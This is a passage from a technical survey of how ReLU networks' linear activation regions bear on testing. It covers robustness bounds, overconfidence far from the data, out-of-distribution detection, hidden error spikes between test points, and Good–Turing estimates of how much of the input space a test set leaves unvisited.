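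Computing the exact regions can still help a tester find surprising behavior, even when the number of regions isn't very informative. Sotoudeh and Thakur also examined ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another one. They varied the distance to the other aircraft along a line and found a stretch where the advice was "strong left" in the middle of a longer stretch of "weak left". Testing points at regular intervals along the same line missed it. The exact method can't miss such a stretch on the line it examines, because the outputs are affine on each piece of the line, so their values at the two ends of a piece determine all the values in between.

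### What a bound on the average slope can rule out

Patel and Montúfar relate local complexity, their measure of how much region boundary lies near the data, to how steeply the network's output changes. They measure steepness by total variation, the average length of the output's gradient over the data distribution and over small random changes to the biases. When total variation is low, a small change to a typical input usually has little effect on the output.

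Their argument starts with a single layer. The length of the output's gradient is at most C times the total length of the gradients of the layer's units, where C limits how much the rest of the network can stretch a change. Adding up the L hidden layers, and using the largest C for all of them, gives

total variation ≤ C/(L × c) × (local complexity + E₁ + E₂)

where c = exp(−η²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)), σ is the standard deviation of the bias noise, and η is any positive number. E₁ allows for units whose z is more than η from zero, and it is proportional to exp(−η²/2σ²)/η² for large η. E₂ allows for units that have no active path to the output. Patel and Montúfar typically measured no such units in fully connected networks of reasonable width, so E₂ is often zero.

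The bound applies to networks with one output, and it assumes that the units' gradients have a limited length and that neighboring activation regions have different slopes. It can also be extremely loose, so having few boundaries near the data doesn't guarantee a gentle slope. For example, a network that computes relu(100x + 1,000) on inputs between 0 and 1 has its only boundary at x = −10, far from the data. With σ = 0.1, its local complexity is practically zero, yet its slope is 100 everywhere on the data. This is consistent with the bound because every z is at least 1,000. If η is smaller than that, E₁ must make up the difference, and if η is larger, c is so close to zero that the bound is uninformative.

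C can also change during training, so the relationship between total variation and local complexity can be more complicated than the bound suggests, as Patel and Montúfar note.

For a classifier with one input, low total variation does give them a guarantee. Suppose the output at a point is more than γ above the decision threshold, and the data density is at least p throughout an interval around the point. If the total variation is at most p × γ, the interval contains no adversarial example. To reach the threshold, the output would have to fall by more than γ within the interval, which alone would add more than p × γ to the total variation. For data spread evenly between 0 and 10, p is 0.1, so with γ = 1 a total variation (average absolute slope) of at most 0.1 is enough.

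This reasoning fails with two or more inputs. Suppose a function on the plane is flat except for a cone-shaped pit of depth 1 and radius r. The slope inside the pit is 1/r and its area is πr², so it adds only πr times the data density to the average. With r = 0.001 and a density of 1, that is about 0.003. A ReLU network can produce a pyramid with almost the same shape, so it can have a low average slope and still have adversarial examples right next to the data. The average also gives no weight to inputs that never occur naturally, which may include deliberately altered images.

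### Confident answers far from the data

Large, simple regions cause the unexpected behavior on inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as its input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

A ReLU network has finitely many regions, and a straight line never returns to an activation region that it has left. A ray from the origin therefore ends up in a last region, which has no outer edge. There, each class's raw output is an affine function of the distance traveled. If the outputs grow at different rates, the gap between the largest output and the others grows without limit. The network's confidence in class k is

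1/(1 + Σ exp(f_j − f_k))

where f_k is the raw output for class k and the sum covers the other classes j. As the gaps grow, each term in the sum shrinks toward zero and the confidence approaches 100%.

The theorem requires that, within each region, no two classes have the same gradient. The seven-region network shows why. Suppose its output f is the raw output for "yes", and the raw output for "no" is always ½. Along the ray through (1, −1), f equals x, so the confidence in "yes" is 98.9% at (5, −5) and above 99.99% at (10, −10). Along the ray through (1, 1), f reaches 1 at (½, ½) and stays there. Both classes then have zero gradient, so the confidence stays at 62% however far out the input is. Hein and colleagues think trained networks hardly ever have such regions, except where their output is constant.

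Dividing all the raw outputs by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only makes the effect appear at a greater distance. Hein and colleagues prove that classifiers built from bell-shaped functions centered on the training points instead assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those points. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports that when tanh units, whose output levels off in both directions, replaced ReLUs, the estimated probabilities settled around 0.8 instead of 1. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of a network built with GELUs, smooth relatives of the ReLU, kept growing on both sides, even though the GELU itself levels off on one side.

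The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. A ray leaves the set of valid images after a short distance, possibly before it reaches its last region. Networks can still be confident about meaningless images. Hein and colleagues reduced this confidence by also training on noise images, with a penalty for confident answers. Penalizing only the noise images themselves left confidence high at nearby points. Penalizing the most confident point they could find near each noise image worked better.

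In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence that regions are larger away from real images. They trained small networks on MNIST digits, then tested them on random inputs and found fewer than one region for every five inputs (a redundancy ratio above 0.8). They suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant ones much the same. But they drew the random inputs from a ball of radius 1, while a typical MNIST image is about 9 units from the origin. If the ball is Euclidean, the random inputs were much closer to one another than MNIST images are, which may be partly why they shared regions.

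### Robustness that arrives late in training

A network's behavior can also change abruptly during training. Humayun and colleagues found that networks could become robust to adversarial changes long after their accuracy on ordinary test images had leveled off. They call this delayed robustness. They attacked the test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, up to a fixed limit per pixel. The limits ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and each attack took 100 steps for MNIST and 10 for the other datasets.

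In their MNIST network, robustness began to rise after about 10,000 training steps, around the time the boundaries began moving away from the data. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 also started to become more robust after about 10,000 steps, and by step 200,000 it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. The same pattern appeared in their convolutional networks, in their Shakespeare transformer, and in a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet).

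Humayun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger regions that this movement leaves around the data. In their experiments, the number of boundaries near the data always started its final fall before robustness improved. Batch normalization weakened that fall in their convolutional network and also removed the late gain in robustness. This fits their explanation, but batch normalization also changes many other things about training. In Patel and Montúfar's MNIST experiment, total variation fell along with local complexity as robustness rose, so the gain could come from gentler slopes instead of fewer boundaries.

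Part of the gain may also come from the choice of attack. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) reproduced the late rise with PGD and a limit of 0.06 per pixel. Its networks were much less accurate under AutoAttack+, a stronger set of attacks, so testing with PGD alone would have overestimated their robustness. PGD depends on the gradient of the network's error, which can become too small for the computer to represent when the network is very confident. The attack can then fail even though adversarial examples exist.

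*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests the causal claim most directly. Massive activations are a few values inside a network that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one of them dominates the values entering a layer, and every unit in the layer gives it enough weight, it also dominates every unit's z. Each z is then far from zero, so the input is far from every boundary in that layer. Fahradyan and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks, including ones with shortcuts that carry values from layer to layer.

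They then set the largest activations in trained networks to zero and, for comparison, zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen activations. The table gives results for a small image transformer (ViT Tiny) and a small language model (GPT). "Unchanged" is the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Network | Set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged | Boundaries near the data |
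|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |

Removing the largest activations brought boundaries closer to the data and made predictions easier to change. This is good evidence that massive activations keep boundaries away from the data, but weaker evidence that the boundaries affect robustness, because removing the activations also damaged the networks. GPT lost more than half its accuracy, and a badly damaged network may change its predictions easily for many other reasons. A better test would move the boundaries while keeping the accuracy and the slopes the same.

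Fahradyan and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack and still saw it rise as boundaries moved away during training, including in an MNIST network where the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.03. That limit is half the one in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, and the networks also differ, so both results can be right.

### Flagging errors and unfamiliar inputs

Activation patterns can also help flag individual predictions that a tester shouldn't trust. The usual method compares an input's pattern with those of the training data, rather than counting the regions around it. A simple alternative is to use the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted label.

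Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, score an input by how many training examples have similar activation patterns and how often the network is wrong on them. They include similar patterns as well as identical ones because most test inputs fall in regions that contain no training examples. A training example counts for less when more of its units are in a different state from the input's. They use only the last ReLU layer to keep the calculation manageable, so their regions are larger than true activation regions.

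The next table shows their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give 50%. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the labels.

| Bad cases | Network | Pattern score | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled CIFAR-10 images | VGG16 | 90.7% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
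| Mislabeled CIFAR-10 images | ResNet50 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-100 images | VGG16 | 85.8% | 85.3% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 images | ResNet50 | 86.2% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| House numbers | VGG16 | 88.6% | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | ResNet50 | 91.5% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

The pattern score was no better than entropy at detecting mistakes on familiar kinds of images, and entropy takes far less computation. The pattern score was better at detecting images from other datasets, especially with ResNet50.

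Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, also look for unfamiliar images. For each channel of a convolutional layer (the outputs of one filter across the image), they record the lowest value, the highest value and the share of positions where the channel is on. They group similar training images and record the range of each measurement within each group. A new image's score is the number of its measurements outside the ranges of the best-fitting group for its predicted label.

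The table gives the AUROC for ResNet18 classifiers. "Far" images, such as digits and textures, look very different from the training data, while "near" images come from similar collections of photographs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Confidence | On/off shares only | All measurements | Weighted by label probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 95.8% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
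| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 72.1% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The on/off shares, which are closest to a pure region statistic, clearly beat confidence on far images. On near images, they did slightly better than confidence for CIFAR-10 and much worse for CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near images share small-scale features, such as edges and textures, with the training data, so measurements from earlier layers barely distinguish the two.

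The last column averages the scores for all labels, weighted by the probability the network gives each one. This raised the result for near CIFAR-100 images from 77.5% to 80.0%, about the same as confidence alone. The improvement came from information in the network's output, which a tester can read without looking at any regions.

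## What does one test reveal about its region and the regions next to it?

One test reveals a ReLU network's exact output everywhere in that test's activation region if the tester can see inside the network. A tester who sees only outputs needs at least n + 1 tests to learn this for a network with n inputs, or 785 for a 784-pixel image. In both cases, the tester still doesn't know whether the output is correct across the region. The number of regions also doesn't limit how much the output can change in untested regions.

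### One test with access to the network

Suppose a tester runs the seven-region network on (¼, ¼) and records which units are on. The pattern is 110, so the tester knows that the output is x + y throughout the triangle where x > 0, y > 0 and x + y ≤ 1. For example, (0.1, 0.7) must give 0.8.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, give closed-form formulas for the affine map and the inequalities that also work for other piecewise linear activation functions. They use the map to explain predictions, since its weights show which input features count for or against a label, and the explanation is the same for every input in the region. According to *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, the calculation takes only slightly more work than running the network.

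### Many tests with outputs only

An affine function of n inputs has n weights and a constant, and each test gives one equation in these n + 1 unknowns. So n + 1 tests determine the function if their points are affinely independent, which in a plane means that the three points don't lie on one line. For example, the seven-region network returns ½ at (¼, ¼), ¾ at (½, ¼) and ¾ at (¼, ½). The only affine function that fits all three is x + y.

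This works only if the points share an affine function. If the tester replaces (½, ¼) with (¾, ½), across the line x + y = 1, the outputs are ½, 1 and ¾. The function 0.5x + y + 0.125 fits them exactly, but it is wrong for the triangle. At (0.1, 0.1) it gives 0.275, but the network returns 0.2.

An extra test at (½, ¼) can reveal the mistake, because the wrong function predicts 0.625 there but the network returns 0.75. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the tester draws the extra points at random from a small cube around the original input, and all n + 2 points agree on one affine function, then that function is correct for all of them with probability 1. If the points disagree, the method halves the width of the cube and draws new points. On images with 784 pixels, it always finished in fewer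 than 20 rounds, or fewer than 16,000 queries per image. The method needs the class probabilities, not just the label, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is affine within a region.

Even then, the tester doesn't know where the region ends. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) finds the first kink along a line by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the left half if the function is not affine there. It assumes that every piece has some minimum length and that no two pieces share an affine function. Without such assumptions, the function could have kinks between two points that appear to lie on the same piece.

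If 10,000 test images each lie in a different region, a tester with access to the network can recover all 10,000 affine maps from those 10,000 tests, while a tester who sees only the outputs needs at least 7.85 million tests.

### Knowing the output is not knowing that it is correct

Suppose the seven-region network again answers "yes" when its output exceeds ½, but the correct answer is "yes" only when x + y exceeds 0.7. Tests at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4) both pass, and they lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary that cuts the triangle. But at (0.3, 0.3) the output is 0.6, so the network wrongly answers "yes".

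The tester can use the affine map to calculate exactly where in the triangle the network answers "yes", but needs a separate source for the correct answers. Here the requirement is a simple inequality, so the tester can compare it with the network's answers and find every error in the triangle. The errors form a strip where x + y is between 0.5 and 0.7. Nobody can write such an inequality for "this image shows a 3", so a tester usually knows the correct answer only for images that someone has labeled.

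### How far a label is guaranteed to hold

A tester can still guarantee that the label stays the same within some distance of a test. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* calculates two distances for an input x:

- the distance to the nearest wall of the region, d_B = min |z(x)|/‖∇z(x)‖ over all hidden units
- the distance to the nearest decision boundary according to the region's own formula, d_D = min (f_c(x) − f_s(x))/‖∇f_c(x) − ∇f_s(x)‖ over every class s other than the predicted class c

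No input closer than the smaller of d_B and d_D has a different label. If d_D is smaller, it is the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary, because everything closer lies inside the region, where the formula holds. If d_B is smaller, the nearest decision boundary could be much farther away than d_B.

At (0.3, 0.3), the decision boundary x + y = ½ is 0.07 away and the nearest wall is 0.28 away, so 0.07 is the exact distance at which the label can first change. At (0.4, 0.4), the decision boundary is 0.21 away, but the wall x + y = 1 is only 0.14 away, so the tester can guarantee the label only up to 0.14.

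In ordinary networks, a region wall almost always comes before the decision boundary. The researchers therefore also trained networks with a penalty that pushes both away from the training images. The table shows results for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The last two columns give averages for the networks trained with the penalty, and the final column shows the smallest alteration they found that changed the label.

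| Dataset | Exact distance found, ordinary training | Exact distance found, with penalty | Guaranteed distance | Smallest change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02% of images | 0.20% | 0.22 | 1.69 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.37% | 11.22% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Traffic signs | 1.12% | 99.97% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The penalty made the guarantee practically exact for traffic signs. For MNIST, the guaranteed distance was equivalent to changing a single pixel by 22% of its range, about an eighth of the smallest change found. The method found almost no exact distances for convolutional networks, with or without the penalty.

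These guarantees apply only to inputs close to a tested input. They ensure that the network gives those inputs the same label as the tested one, even if that label is wrong.

### A spike between the tests

Three ReLUs are enough to hide an arbitrarily large error between two tests. For a network with one input, the function

(H/w) × [relu(x − c + w) − 2·relu(x − c) + relu(x − c − w)]

is zero up to c − w, rises to H at c, falls back to zero at c + w and stays there. He, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements*, give a version that also allows the two sides to have different widths.

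Suppose the correct output is zero everywhere, and a tester checks the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With c = 0.55, w = 0.01 and H = 1,000, all eleven tests pass, but the output at 0.55 is 1,000. The network has four linear regions. Raising H to a million makes the error a thousand times larger without changing the number of regions.

A tester with access to the network can see that all three units are off at 0.5 and on at 0.6, so at least three boundaries lie between those tests, and the tester can find them by searching along the line. A tester who sees only outputs finds the same constant function, zero, on both sides and has no reason to look between them.

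He, Li and colleagues prove that a network with two or more inputs needs at least two hidden layers to represent such spikes in general. The number of linear regions can still be small. With two inputs, a spike with a triangular base has three sloping sides, which make four regions together with the flat area around it. With 784 inputs, the equivalent shape needs only 786. Random tests are very unlikely to hit the spike. If its base fits inside a cube half as wide as the range of each pixel, the base takes up at most 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the space of possible images, or about one part in 10²³⁶.

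These spikes were constructed deliberately, but training could also produce spikes if a network memorizes wrong labels. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) shows that a smooth function with a narrow spike at each noisy training point can fit all the noise and still predict well on average, so a low average error doesn't rule out spikes.

They also prove that infinitely wide ordinary ReLU networks do not behave this way when the number of inputs is fixed. When these networks fit noise, the errors spread out around the training points and together fill a fixed share of the input space, however much data there is, so random tests would find them far more easily. To get narrow spikes, Haas and colleagues had to add small, rapid oscillations to the ReLU. Their proof treats training as a form of kernel regression, a simpler method that very wide networks can approximate, so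 it doesn't rule out spikes in networks of ordinary size.

### A thousand harmless kinks

A network can also have many linear regions while its output barely changes. For example, suppose a network returns zero for every input between 0 and 1, and we add 1,000 units that switch on at 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.0025 and so on up to 0.9995, with output weights that alternate between 0.001 and −0.001. The slope then alternates between 0 and 0.001, so the interval has 1,001 linear regions instead of one, but the output never rises above 0.0005.

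The spike adds three regions and an error of 1,000, while the kinks add 1,000 regions and an error of at most 0.0005. Gamba and colleagues also observed that trained networks can have many neighboring regions with nearly the same affine function. The number of regions therefore doesn't limit the size of an error. It does limit how often the label can change along a line, but the limit is usually far too high to be useful.

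A bound on the slope would limit the size of an error between tests. If the slope is never more than K and the tests are 0.1 apart, the output at any point between them differs from its value at the nearest test by at most 0.05 × K.

### How many neighbors does a region have?

A single test gives the affine map only for its own region, so a tester might also check the regions across its walls. For almost all weights, crossing a wall switches exactly one unit. A tester who knows the network's weights can flip that unit in the activation pattern and calculate the neighbor's affine map without running another test.

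In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) treat the regions as a graph, linking every two that share a wall. They prove that, for almost all weights, the regions of a fully connected network with n inputs have at most 2n neighbors on average, whatever the network's width and depth.

The proof adds one unit at a time, starting from a single region with no walls. Suppose a new unit's boundary consists of p flat pieces that meet along q folds or crossings. Each piece cuts one region in two, so the new unit adds p regions. Each piece is also a new wall, and each fold or crossing splits an old wall in two, so the unit adds p + q walls. The boundary has n − 1 dimensions, one fewer than the input space, and the same argument in that lower dimension shows that q is at most (n − 1)p. The unit therefore adds at most n × p walls, so the total number of walls is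 never more than n times the number of regions. Each wall separates two regions, so a region has at most 2n neighbors on average.

In the seven-region network, the first two lines make four regions and four walls. The third line crosses both, adding three regions and three walls and splitting two existing walls in two, for a total of seven regions and nine walls. Each wall borders two regions, so the average region has 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbors, compared with the limit of 4. Larger networks come closer to their limit. In networks with five inputs, where the limit is 10, and four layers of 16 units, Gaines and Bi found about five million regions with an average of 9.8 neighbors. They estimated that the two regions farthest apart in this graph were about 71 steps from each other.

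For images with 784 pixels, regions have at most 1,568 neighbors on average, but the regions a tester reaches may have more. In three experiments with trained networks, regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2n neighbors, where n is the number of inputs. Two of those experiments covered only part of the graph because Gaines and Bi stopped the search at eight million regions. The image experiments also used 5 or 10 internal features as inputs instead of pixels.

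### The cost of checking neighbors

Each hidden unit gives one inequality for a region, but many of these are redundant, so Gaines and Bi solve one linear program per unit to find which ones form the region's walls. In region 101 of the small network, for example, y ≤ 0 and x + y > 1 already imply x > 0, so the first unit forms no wall there. For 10,000 tests in different regions of a network with 1,024 hidden units, this method takes about ten million linear programs. With 1,568 neighbors per region, there would be up to 15.7 million neighbors to check. A second step outward could add more than a million regions for each test.

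A tester who wants only to guarantee a label can save work by crossing the nearest walls first. At (0.4, 0.4), the nearest wall leads to region 111, where the output is always 1 and the answer is always "yes". The next wall is 0.4 away, beyond the decision boundary, so checking one neighbor raises the guaranteed distance from 0.14 to 0.21, the exact distance to the decision boundary. In the networks trained with the penalty, checking up to five neighbors raised the average guaranteed distance from 0.22 to 0.29 for MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.41 for FashionMNIST.

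In *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) continue this search until the nearest unexplored wall is a decision boundary, which gives the exact distance to that boundary. Their program, GeoCert, solves an optimization problem to find the distance to a wall. In *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) instead measure the distance to the flat surface that contains the wall. This is much faster, but the search can enter unnecessary regions and sometimes ends without an answer.

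The table compares the two programs on MNIST networks. Fromherz and colleagues tested 100 images per network and gave each program 120 seconds per image to determine whether any change of up to 0.25 could alter the label.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert, median time | GeoCert, out of time | Fast projections, median time | Fast projections, out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 units | 11 s | 9 | 0.01 s | 1 |
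| 6 of 20 units | 79 s | 42 | 0.2 s | 7 |
| 9 of 20 units | over 120 s | 80 | 7.4 s | 37 |
| 3 of 40 units | over 120 s | 73 | 6.7 s | 37 |

Even the faster method timed out on more than a third of the images for a network with 120 hidden units. But on a FashionMNIST network with 2,000 hidden units, trained with the penalty that pushes walls away, it took a median of 0.06 seconds and never timed out. The running time therefore depends heavily on how many walls lie near the input, not just on the size of the network.

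Checking only the immediately neighboring regions can also give false reassurance. With the spike alone, the region containing a test at 0.5 borders the spike's rising side, so checking that neighbor reveals a slope of 100,000. If the network also has the thousand tiny kinks, the slopes in the neighboring regions differ from the slope at the test by only 0.001, and the spike begins 41 boundaries away.

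## What share of the regions that matter does a test set reach?

A test set of a few thousand inputs probably reaches almost none of the activation regions that occur in use, unless the network is very small. In experiments with image classifiers, nearly every image fell in its own region, so a new image will usually fall in a region that contains no test input. Testers can reduce the chance of this to a few percent by considering only one late layer or by grouping similar activation patterns. But the network can still be right on some inputs in a group and wrong on others.

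### Nearly every image had a region to itself

Most of the evidence comes from a 2021 study by He and colleagues, who introduced the redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n for n inputs that fall in m activation regions. They trained nine convolutional networks, five on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, and the ratio was almost zero for all of them.

The ratio was high only in very narrow networks. On MNIST, the width of a single hidden layer ranged from 3 to 100 units. With 3 units, the ratio was nearly 1. It had to be, because three units have at most eight on/off patterns, so 60,000 training images must give a ratio of at least 0.9998. This minimum soon disappears as the layer widens, since 20 units allow more than a million patterns, and the measured ratio fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, networks with five hidden layers of 10 units each already had ratios of about 0.1 on the training images and 0.04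 on the test images.

The ratio also fell as training went on, but a ratio near zero doesn't show that a network has learned anything, because an untrained MNIST network had one too. The ratio must therefore have risen early in training before it fell. Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021), in *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, found a similar sequence on CIFAR-10, where the number of distinct patterns dropped in the first training steps and then slowly recovered.

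Region migration, the movement of boundaries away from the data late in training, could raise the ratio again. He and colleagues trained MNIST networks for 2,000 epochs, or about 940,000 steps, and reported only a falling ratio. But those networks had one hidden layer of 40 to 60 units, and Humayun and colleagues saw migration in deeper and wider ones, so it is still unknown whether the ratio rises again in larger networks.

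Training on more examples also lowered the ratio, even though inputs in a larger set are more likely to share regions. The ratio fell on the test images too, whose number did not change. He and colleagues suggest that a larger training set leads the network to divide the space near the data more finely, and that this outweighs the extra sharing expected from more inputs.

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023) independently report in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* that fewer than 1% of the training images shared a linear region in simple MNIST networks. Kharel and colleagues' 2,048 artificial inputs seem to be an exception. They occupied orders of magnitude fewer regions than the network's 51,712 parameters. If that means at least a hundred times fewer, the inputs shared about 517 regions or fewer, for a ratio of at least 0.75. The near-zero ratios come from small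 photographs and handwritten digits, so a tester with another kind of data should measure the ratio again.

### Why the share of all regions is a poor measure

The share of all regions visited is a poor measure of a test set's coverage because it depends on the network's size as well as on the tests. In the earlier example of one hidden layer with 100 units and 784 pixels, 60,000 tests in different regions would reach only about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ of the total. Adding one unit would double the number of regions and halve the share, although the tests would be no worse.

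Sattelberg and colleagues point out that some regions may contain no data. The share also gives the same weight to a region the system enters every day as to one it never enters.

A more useful measure is how often the system will enter a region that no test has visited. The unvisited probability mass is the probability that a new input from the operational distribution, the distribution of inputs the system receives in use, lands in such a region. Statisticians call the general version the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything absent from a sample.

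In the small network, for example, the four tests at (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (¼, ¼) leave three of the seven regions, or 43%, unvisited. Suppose the inputs in use are spread evenly over the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. Two of the unvisited regions, 101 and 011, lie outside this square. The third, 111, covers one eighth of it, so the unvisited mass is only 0.125.

### Estimating the unvisited mass

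For a real system, nobody knows the probability of each region, but the tests themselves provide an estimate. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, is

unvisited mass ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of regions that exactly one test visited.

This works because a test is alone in its region exactly when the other n − 1 tests missed that region. If the tests are independent draws from the same distribution, any of them could equally well have been the last, so the share of tests that are alone in their regions estimates the chance that the next test lands in a new region. Strictly, it estimates that chance after n − 1 tests instead of n, but the difference is at most 1/n on average.

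*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the estimate to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge what share of animals belong to undiscovered species. In software testing, program paths take the place of species. The paper applied the estimate to fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. After 12 hours, a fuzzer called AFL had run 63.6 million inputs on an image-processing library, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below 1 in a million.

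AFL does not draw its inputs independently, because it builds new ones from interesting old ones. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But the estimates apply to the inputs AFL can generate, which may differ greatly from the inputs users supply.

### What 10,000 tests would show

We can apply the same method to activation regions by combining Böhme's method with the redundancy ratio, an inference that neither study makes. Suppose 10,000 tests fall in 9,990 regions, a redundancy ratio of 0.001. If the repeats are spread out as much as possible, ten regions contain two tests each and the other 9,980 contain one, which gives the lowest possible estimate, 0.998. If all the repeats are in one region, 9,989 regions contain a single test, which gives the highest, 0.9989. In general, the estimate is never less than 1 minus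 twice the redundancy ratio, so a ratio near zero means an estimate near one.

According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error in the estimate of the unvisited mass is at most about 0.6179/n for n tests, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 tests, the typical error is then below 0.008, and an error above 0.036 has a probability of less than 5%. The true unvisited mass is therefore very likely above 0.96.

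Böhme also estimates how many paths exist in total, using a formula from ecology called Chao1. For regions, and leaving out a factor very close to 1, it is

total ≈ m + f₁²/(2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of regions that exactly two tests visited. With 9,980 regions visited once and ten visited twice, the total is about 5 million, so the tests have reached about 0.2% of the regions that occur in use. This number is rough, because it depends on only ten repeats, and statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound. More testing would help very little. If there were 5 million equally likely regions, 100,000 tests would still leave an unvisited mass of 0.98.

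Böhme estimated that a week of fuzzing had found 99.7% of the paths that AFL could reach in the image library. A tester could use that estimate to decide when to stop. For a network with nearly one region per image, however, the estimate would be almost the same after any practical number of tests.

All of this requires the tests to be independent draws from the operational distribution. Suppose a tester takes images from a video, and each scene contributes two nearly identical frames that share a region. No region has exactly one test, so the estimate is zero, even if every new scene lands in a new region. The opposite error occurs if the tester deliberately picks each input from a different region. Every region tested has exactly one test, so the estimate is 1, even if most inputs in use fall in a few regions the tests have reached.

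### Merging regions lowers the number

A tester can group activation regions, just as AFL groups program paths that take the same steps through the code a similar number of times.

Merging regions can never raise the unvisited mass, because a group counts as visited once a test reaches any part of it. Without merging, the estimate in the example is at least 0.998. A tester could instead put all inputs with the same predicted digit in one group. A small number of tests would then visit all ten groups and bring the unvisited mass to zero, but would reveal almost nothing about where the network makes mistakes.

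In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the same effect with groups that do not depend on the network. They sorted 1,533 recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 groups by the wearer's activity. Adding sensor tilt made 44 groups, and adding movement intensity made 78. Each refinement increased the share of the data in groups with too few examples. With much finer groups, they report that about 95% of the probability lies in groups with fewer than five examples. They present this as a Good–Turing method but calculated the results from observed frequencies, which give every unseen group a probability of zero, so the 95% leaves out the unseen groups.

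### One layer at a time

One way to merge regions is to record the pattern of only a single layer. He et al. tried this in CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers of 40 units each. Almost every image had its own pattern in the first layer. More images shared patterns in later layers, even though all the layers had the same width.

This does not hold for every architecture. Hartmann and colleagues recorded the pattern of all filters at each position in the CIFAR-10 training images, and measured how evenly the positions were spread over the possible patterns. In trained networks without skip connections (shortcuts that carry values past a layer), the spread fell in the last group of layers. In residual networks, which have these shortcuts, it came close to its maximum there. With 64 filters, nearly every position in every image therefore had its own pattern.

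Looking at one position instead of the whole image also merges regions. An early layer of their residual network had 16 filters, so at most 65,536 patterns were possible at each position. The 50,000 training images contain about 51 million positions, so the redundancy ratio for positions must be above 0.998. He and colleagues found a ratio near zero for whole images in a similar network.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, measured the unvisited share directly for one layer of an MNIST network. Their monitor recorded the activation pattern of the last hidden layer, which had 40 units, for every correctly classified training image. Of the validation images, 7.66% produced a pattern that the monitor had not recorded for their class.

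A monitor like this warns its users when an input produces an unseen pattern. The review *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that such a pattern may mean the developers collected too little data or that the input is unlike the training data. A monitor that recorded the patterns of all layers would warn about almost every image and so be useless.

### Treating similar patterns as one

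Testers can also merge patterns that differ in only a few units. One reason this may work is that He and colleagues found that images of the same class tend to have similar patterns. They classified test images using only activation patterns, giving each image the most common label among the training images with the nearest patterns, and were 98.6% to 99.5% accurate for their five convolutional MNIST networks.

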